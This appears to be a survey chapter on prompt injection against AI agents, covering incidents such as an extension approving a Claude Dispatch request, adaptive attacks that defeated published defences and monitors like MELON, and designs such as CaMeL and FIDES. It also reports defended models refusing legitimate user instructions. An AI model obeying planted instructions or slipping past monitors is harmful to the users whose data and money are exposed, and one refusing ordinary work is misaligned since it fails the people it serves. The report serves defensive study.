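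The company Forever Security later demonstrated attacks that exploited similar failures. In September 2026, its researchers showed that one extension could take over AI features in five browser products, including Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants*, 2026). Each product accepted commands from a trusted web page, and the extension changed that page. On Comet, the extension could read any file on the user's computer.

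In November, the company demonstrated an attack through Dispatch, which lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude on their computer. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes how an extension posed as the user and asked Claude to install a software package. Claude didn't install it at first because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a follow-up message. Claude also asked for approval, but the request appeared on the page that the extension controlled, and a script clicked "Allow" in place of the user.

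The researchers said Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch. In Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, the researcher who found the flaw objected that other Claude features let a web page direct an agent on the user's computer in the same way, but he had not yet published tests of those features. Forever Security knew of no real attacks that used either of the two techniques it had demonstrated.

### Injections found on the public web

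In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, but a simple search like this mostly finds articles about prompt injection. To remove these false alarms, Google's model Gemini judged whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

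Many of the remaining injections were pranks or tried to make assistants recommend a business. Others told AI systems to stay away, and one sent them to a page of endless text. A small number tried to steal data or delete files. Google found little sophistication in these attempts, and no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

The number of pages in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The search also missed unusual wording and most social media, and could not cover private emails, where an attack like EchoLeak would appear.

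*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a clearer case of criminal intent. In December 2025, the team found a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Some were in invisible type, some in code that ran only after the page loaded, and some in several languages. The page's author had labelled the methods in the code, which suggests that the author was trying every method they knew. Other pages were written to make agents buy a subscription or wipe a database.

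Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using indirect injection, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack succeeded against an advertising checker in use. Google and Unit 42 both found planted text, which is good evidence that attackers are trying, but neither study measured how often agents followed the planted instructions.

### How attacks have become longer

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

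1. The attacker's text gets into the prompt.
2. It overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. It finds out what the agent can reach.
4. It arranges to survive beyond one answer.
5. It fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. It spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. It does the intended harm.

An attack can skip stages, and none in their collection has more than five.

| Period | Attacks in the collection | With four or more stages |
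|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The table adds up to 22 attacks with four or more stages, although the paper gives "at least twenty-one" in its abstract and at least fifteen in its introduction. The trend is the same with any of these figures, but it may not show what criminals are doing, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases and researchers who want to publish something new have a reason to build more elaborate attacks.

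An attack can also easily count as having several stages. Nearly every attack in the collection has at least three, because it gets its text into the prompt, overrides some instruction or control and does harm. EchoLeak has a fourth because its email stays in the inbox, where Copilot can find it again. Dividing attacks into stages still helps defenders, because it shows that they have several chances to stop an attack after the model has read the injected text. For instance, a product that never saves outside text as a memory blocks one way for an attack to last beyond a single answer.

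One of the 36 cases involved a transfer of money. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to pay out $47,000. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first real financial damage from promptware. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages and the wallet was the prize, so the winner was playing as intended.

The small number of known victims is only weak evidence that few exist, because a theft may leave no trace the victim can see. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, hidden text in an email made the agent find private data in the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from the AI service's own servers,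 so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily have recorded the transfer.

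## Training and filtering against injection, and the attacks that broke them, 2023 to 2025

AI companies and outside researchers tried to stop models from following injected text, as well as closing the routes by which data left the companies' products. They marked text from outside sources, trained models to give it less authority, and scanned it with separate detectors. Most of these defences did well in their designers' tests but failed against attackers who studied them.

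### Marking outside text

Spotlighting changes outside text so that all of it looks different from the developer's instructions. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything written that way. Microsoft's Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
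- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing an instruction to answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, the attack succeeded on 50 to 60 per cent of the documents. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiting halved the rate, datamarking lowered it to 3.1 per cent and encoding lowered it to zero. But GPT-3.5 often misread encoded text, so only stronger models such as GPT-4 could use encoding. The researchers also defined success narrowly, counting an attack as failed if the model wrote a proper summary and mentioned the keyword too.

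Hines and colleagues pointed out weaknesses in their own defenses. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the system prompt can type the closing symbol. They also noted that an attack written without spaces escapes simple datamarking. They suggested placing the marks at random and choosing a new marker for each request. A marker of five characters drawn from a set of 30 has about 24 million possible values.

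Hines and colleagues did not know why spotlighting worked. Google researchers later found, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that it mainly breaks up the tokens of the injected text, which makes the model less likely to treat it as an instruction. Hines and colleagues compared spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices over the same line at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people still made free calls by imitating the tones.

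### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its inputs by authority (*The Instruction Hierarchy*, 2024). The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tools, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should agree to answer in Spanish but not to sell a car for a dollar.

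The researchers taught the model which instructions to follow by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, between the system prompt and the user's message. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from one place. They taught it which instructions to ignore by training it to give the answer it would have given without seeing those instructions. They also trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, and rewarded it when it misled the first model.

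The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63 per cent, and resistance to kinds of attack it had not covered by up to 34 per cent. Just describing the ranking in a system prompt worked much less well. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected strong attacks to keep working.

Some models were trained to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. If a shop's returns policy tells the assistant to ask for photos, and the harness retrieves that policy as a tool result, the assistant may therefore stop asking. The shop can put the policy in the system prompt, but it must keep buyers' reviews out of that prompt. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that providers still train models to trust text according to its label, so a wrong label gives an attacker's text more influence.

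### Training on separate channels

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised query. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program joins them with reserved markers. The program deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeating until none are left, because deleting one copy can join the pieces of another. The researchers trained models on ordinary examples and on examples whose data contained a second instruction that the correct answer ignored.

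StruQ cut the success rate of handwritten attacks on two small open models from as high as 96 per cent to at most 2 per cent, with little loss of usefulness. Automated attacks succeeded more often, and a gradient search like the one behind the gibberish jailbreaks of 2023 still worked in 58 per cent of cases on one model and 56 per cent on the other. Chen and colleagues wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

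Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced the weakness to the training, which had shown the model right answers but no wrong ones. If a classifier has two labels, making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can write *V*^*L* different answers of *L* tokens, so raising the probability of one hardly affects the answer that the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For an input *x* that contains an injection, *y*⁺ is the answer to the developer's instruction and *y*⁻ the answer to the attacker's. The loss is

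−ln *σ*( *β* ln[*π*(*y*⁺|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* ln[*π*(*y*⁻|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] ).

Here *π* is the probability the model gives an answer, *π*₀ is the probability it gave before this training, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes *y*⁻ a thousand times less likely and does not change the probability of *y*⁺, the loss falls to 0.41.

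SecAlign stopped every handwritten attack in its designers' tests. The strongest automated attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time on a Llama 3 model with SecAlign, 45 per cent with StruQ and 97 per cent with no defence. On a Mistral model, the rates were 1, 27 and 89 per cent. Chen and colleagues took these results as a hint that secure language models might be possible.

The tests nearly always injected the same instruction, to print a fixed word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used more varied tasks. The gradient search then scored above 0.80 out of 1 against StruQ and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of two benchmarks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also broke defences of this type with attacks that used the models' internals.

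One likely reason is that the training attacks were weak. Adversarial training for images computes a new attack at every step, but the gradient search for text took over 30 minutes per example. SecAlign therefore used simple handwritten injections prepared in advance.

These models can also ignore instructions that the user wants them to follow. In *ReasAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign, to complete the tasks in an email from a co-worker. It replied that it saw no tasks. On a benchmark where outside text often contains instructions that the user needs, it scored 56.4 per cent for usefulness, against 78.2 per cent for an undefended Llama model.

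### AgentDojo

An injection that only makes a model print a fixed word does no damage. For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built simulated accounts in which an agent uses tools for a user and an attacker has planted text in emails, files or web pages.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
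| Slack | 21 | 5 | Invite someone whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

Pairing every user task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 in the current version.

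AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. An agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would do badly on both utility scores. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks the results.

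Without any attack, the 2024 models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks. A standard injection, which told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's, succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 per cent of cases. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of the text, it succeeded in 92 per cent. When the injection called the user by the wrong name, the overall rate fell to about 23 per cent. As in earlier tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task too.

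Debenedetti and colleagues supplied only a few general attacks and expected others to add attacks adapted to each defence, but designers of later defences often ran only the supplied ones.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector, such as the classifier that EchoLeak got past, screens outside text for injections before the main model reads it. A developer can add one without retraining the main model. In AgentDojo, a detector from Protect AI reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to about 8 per cent, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

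False alarms matter even more in an ordinary inbox, where attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 email in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Among 10,000 emails it raises on average 0.95 real alarms and 99.99 false ones:

P(malicious | alarm) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094.

Only about 1 alarm in 106 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent changes this to 1 in 101. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 makes about half of the alarms real, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

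If the shop receives 500 emails a day, its staff would have to read about five wrongly flagged ones daily and would see a real attack about once every three weeks. They could manage that, but they may stop reading carefully if they see a hundred false alarms for each real attack. The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps catching 95 per cent of attacks, and an attacker can lower that rate by rewording the email.

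### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past eight defences with adaptive attacks, each more than half the time. A larger test followed in October from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Carlini had helped break the image defences of 2018. They attacked 12 defences:

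- changes to the prompt: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the outside text) and RPO, which computes a protective addition to the prompt
- training: StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers
- detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor
- secret checks: Data Sentinel and MELON.

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other defenses protect against prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

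The researchers used four kinds of attack, all of which involved proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The gradient attack used the target model's weights and was tried only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model rewrote its text over five rounds using the target's replies, and the researchers trained that model on the scores its texts received. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote variations on earlier attempts and another model graded them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind came from people in an online contest.

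Eight of the defences were tested against the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, while the other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Success of AgentDojo's standard attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
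| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Meta SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2 per cent attack success rate on AgentDojo. Among the remaining four defences, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

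Many of the winning texts read like routine office instructions. They presented the attacker's action as a required step, such as logging a request, before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model treats the attacker's step as part of that request. Detectors can't easily catch these texts without also flagging a lot of legitimate office email.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. On a Llama model, the search got past this defence in 76 per cent of cases when its input left out how MELON works, and in 95 per cent when its input included those details. It reached the higher rate by writing instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising.

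More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, wrote a text to plant, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Shorter successful texts scored more points. Together, the participants beat every challenge, including 29 combinations of model, task and defence that were also used to test the search attack. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of those 29, and the best single participant on 75 per cent.

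Most individual submissions failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, MELON cut the share that succeeded from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. On five of six models, a larger share succeeded with PromptGuard than without it, probably because participants differed in skill and effort, not because the detector made attacks easier.

The 12 defences faced different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. The results also vary with the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never worked, while the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence and 47 per cent with spotlighting. A defence that adds almost no protection to one model can therefore make attacks on another less successful. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and providers have since trained newer ones specifically to resist injection.

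Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers published up to October 2025 and found that designers still tested defences mainly on fixed, handwritten attacks. When the researchers then tested eight defences themselves, none combined strong security, usefulness and speed.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Designers of defences often reply that tests like these give attackers more access than they would have in practice. Chen and colleagues, who designed SecAlign, note that real attackers rarely have a model's weights. Li and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that attackers can change everything around an agent, and limit attackers to public channels such as emails and reviews.

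Neither objection does much to weaken Nasr and colleagues' results. Only the gradient attack needed the model's weights, and the attackers in AgentDojo could write only where an outsider might. Wang and colleagues found that 28 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed described attacks that needed no access to a model's internals. But the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study had unusually good feedback. The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores, and the contestants could watch the agent work. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger sees neither, and doesn't know what the stranger will ask the assistant.

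Feedback matters a great deal to attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had a language model attack other models over several rounds in 21 scenarios. Its first attempts succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time. An attacker with one try and no feedback is therefore much weaker than the ones in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

But attackers can often practise on their own accounts first. If an assistant is widely sold, an attacker can sign up, test a few dozen injections on their own inbox, and send the victim only the one that worked. It may fail because the victim's emails and questions are different, but sending it to a thousand people costs almost nothing.

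The shop's attacker can practise in the chat window, where the assistant's replies show how close each attempt came. If each attempt has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, as in the contest against MELON, and attempts are independent, the attacker needs about 173 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. The shop could notice 173 odd messages about a lamp from one account, but they would be harder to spot if they were spread across 50 accounts.

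The designers' reply therefore supports using these defences against casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for that. But it doesn't justify letting a model pay refunds without other checks just because almost no attacks in a fixed set got past its defence.

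## Designs that limit the damage when the model is fooled, 2023 to 2026

No training method or filter stops every injection, so a developer can assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and build the rest of the product so that the attacker gains little. The protection comes mainly from the ordinary software around the model, which doesn't follow instructions written in an email.

### Two models, one without tools

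In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model handles both texts only by name, so an instruction in the email can't reach the model that has the tools. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged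 model only if software can check that output, for example a category from a fixed list.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes products harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use an injected summary to try to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

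*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further weakness, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there while still following the steps the user wanted.

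### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs something from outside text.
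3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Bob's address would carry a label showing that it came from the meeting notes. A policy could then require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to an address from that source.

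### A refund request under CaMeL

CaMeL trusts whoever makes the request. This suits an employee's assistant, but the shop can't trust its customers. It therefore has to write the request itself and treat the customer's email as outside text. Suppose its mail software matches the sender's verified address to order 8841 and asks the privileged model to refund that order if email 512 reports damage. The model writes a program like this one without seeing the email:

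```
order = look_up_order(8841)
email = read_email(512)
damaged = ask_quarantined_model("Does the writer report damage?",
                                email, answer="yes or no")
if damaged == "yes":
    refund(account=order.payment_account, amount=order.price)
```

The shop's policy allows a refund only if the account comes from the order record and the sum is at most 100 euros.

| What the email contains | What happens |
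|---|---|
| An instruction to send other customers' addresses to an outsider | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the model reading the email has no tools |
| An instruction to pay the refund into another account | The refund goes to the account that paid for the order |
| A false statement that the lamp arrived cracked | The shop pays the refund |
| An instruction to answer "yes" whatever the email says | The shop pays the refund if the quarantined model obeys |

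The privileged model might instead have written a program that takes the account number from the email. That number would carry the email's label, and the policy would block the payment.

The false damage report succeeds because the program pays the refund if the answer is "yes", and the attacker only needs a lie in the data to produce that answer. A policy against refunds that depend on a customer's statement would also block every honest claim. Checking the photo helps, but the photo comes from the customer too. The shop can still lose 45 euros, as it could to any dishonest customer, but the refund goes to the account that bought the lamp, so an outsider can't collect it.

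### What CaMeL achieves and what it cannot do

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of user tasks with its security guarantees on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts, while an undefended agent completed 84 per cent. The guarantees depend on somebody writing and maintaining correct policies.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but suggest that it reduces task completion more than earlier tests indicated. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten defences with a program that rewrote its injections based only on whether earlier ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models tested.

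In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They set no policies, so they measured only the effect of fixing the program in advance. In 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and from 1.5 to zero on Claude Fable 5. No attack succeeded on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show resistance to an attacker who adapts.

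On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest. More capable models seem better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

Most of the failures happened because the system had to plan before reading the data. If a user asks for everything on a to-do list at some web address to be done, an ordinary agent can read the list and then choose its tools, but CaMeL's program must already contain the necessary steps. A fixed program can also miss a problem that a model would notice. In several of the maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program used that data.

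CaMeL can also label a value as trusted when it depends on untrusted data. For example, a program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this finding to other researchers and acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL has the same flaw.

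They also found that several agents can be unsafe together even if each of them uses CaMeL. In one test, a user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injection. The coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In the researchers' fix, agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. This blocked every attack in their tests.

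### Information-flow labels in FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system, uses similar labels but lets the model choose its steps one at a time, as ordinary agents do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are those on both lists:

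readers(*a* combined with *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*).

For example, the shop's assistant might draft a reply from an order record, which the customer and staff may read, and a fraud note, which only staff may read. Only people allowed to read both sources may read the draft, so the software won't send it to the customer.

FIDES can enforce two main rules. An agent may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if its decision rests on trusted data. It may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

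The first rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the agent reads one email from a stranger, all its later decisions rest partly on untrusted data. FIDES therefore stores such text under a name, as in Willison's pattern, and lets a quarantined model answer questions about it in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, which is far too little to contain a new instruction. So a policy can allow the agent to act on these answers, though an attacker may still cause a wrong answer.

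In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its rules and never against FIDES with them. These counts leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged. The researchers had labelled every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, so no attack came through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A developer has to work out which fields an attacker could write to, and one wrong label may be enough to let an attack through.

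The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but in most settings they reduced task completion by more. The table gives the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
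| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. In the travel setting, the rules let the agent use many tools even after it had read untrusted text, so FIDES's extra steps helped little, and GPT-4o often handled them badly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points.

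### Simpler patterns for narrower products

A product with a few fixed jobs may not need an interpreter that tracks labels. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

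| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a different action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about their own document |
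| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only by name | Change the text behind the name |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the query made from the message |

The researchers apply these patterns to ten products, including a furniture shop's chatbot. They suggest an action selector for it, with context minimisation if a model has to reword the results. They assume that this chatbot doesn't retrieve product reviews, but the lamp shop's assistant does. For reviews they propose map-reduce, in which a model reads each review separately and only ticks categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary code counts the ticks. A planted instruction to visit a fake refund site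 then can't reach the answer. An attacker can still get every category ticked, but could have done that by writing a glowing review. The customer doesn't see the reviewers' own words or anything that fits no category.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quicker check. According to Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, it draws on his three conditions for data theft and on a rule from Google's Chrome team. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

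- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule covers changes as well as communication, so it also applies to the false refund. The shop's assistant has all three properties, but the shop could split it into one assistant that reads reviews but can't see orders and another that handles refunds but never sees reviews. The refund assistant would still read customers' messages, so it would need supervision. The rule is easy to remember but coarse, because it treats a 45-euro refund to the original card much like a transfer to any account.

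### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing connections

Much of the protection comes from an older principle called least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The shop can restrict two of its tools this way without affecting honest customers. Its order tool can take the customer's identity from the website login, so the model can't retrieve anyone else's records. Its refund tool can accept only an order number, while the shop's own code sets the amount and account.

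Least privilege also applies to what the model reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that needs to know when its user is free. If the calendar tool returns only free times, without event descriptions, an attacker can't inject instructions through an invitation's description.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs using only certain files and network connections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes code to analyse a database, and see no loss of usefulness. The sandbox keeps harmful code away from the company's other systems, but private data can still leave in the agent's charts and answers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar leak, in which an injected agent whose sandbox permits email puts private data in a message that looks normal. Checking each email's contents and recipient against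 labels like CaMeL's can address this.

Restricting outgoing connections can stop data theft after the model has been fooled. In his 2023 proposal, Willison recommended that assistants show only links and images whose addresses match an approved list. EchoLeak later got past a safeguard of this kind.

OpenAI introduced a stricter design for ChatGPT in February 2026, an optional Lockdown Mode for people at high risk of attack, such as executives. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request carries stolen data out of OpenAI's network. Users lose access to current pages and some other features. A stored page can still contain an injection that makes the answer wrong.

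### Human approval

Asking a person before every risky action may be the simplest safeguard, but in 2023 Willison predicted that it would fail because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limitation, since the system's policies can produce many requests for approval.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of requests for permission, and it introduced a mode in which a classifier makes some of these decisions. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved something they should have refused. Willison mentions one case: Troy Hunt, an experienced security researcher, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 when he was tired from jet lag.

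Even an attentive person can approve an attack that they can't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injected assistant can hide private data in an email as invisible characters. A coding agent can add a harmful package to a program's list of requirements, and the programmer may later install it. The approval request must also appear where an attacker can't answer it. In the attack on Claude's Dispatch feature, a script clicked "Allow".

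Approval probably works best when requests are rare and easy to judge. A shop employee can quickly assess a request to refund 180 euros to the card used for order 8841 when the photo appears next to the request. If the shop's code handles smaller refunds within fixed limits, the employee may see only a few such requests a day.

### Models that check other models' actions

In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second model inspects every tool call before the software carries it out. It sees the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short summary of earlier steps, but not the outside text itself. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user wanted. If a check fails, it explains the problem and the agent tries again.

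Attacks succeeded in 0.65 per cent of cases on average, and the agent completed only 1.45 per cent fewer tasks than without a defence. These figures are weaker evidence of security than CaMeL's, although they look better. Ying and colleagues tested only handwritten attacks, and an adaptive attacker may find a harmful call that the second model accepts. The software also carries out the agent's second attempt without checking it again.

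Google uses a related design in Chrome, whose agent can browse for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a separate model that reviews each proposed action and sees only a description of it, not the web page. Other software limits which sites the agent may read from or act on during a task. Google names the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL as influences. The reviewing model can make mistakes, while the limit on sites is closer to the fixed rules in CaMeL.

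### Do the limits remove what makes agents useful?

People want agents largely because they can read something and work out what to do next, an ability that CaMeL and FIDES deliberately restrict. Wang and colleagues argue that many defences look good only because benchmarks contain few tasks that require this ability, so an agent can complete most of the test even when its defence blocks outside text almost completely. On their own benchmark, which includes such tasks, some defences refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex work. Agents with defences that control their actions also cost up to three times as much to run as undefended agents.

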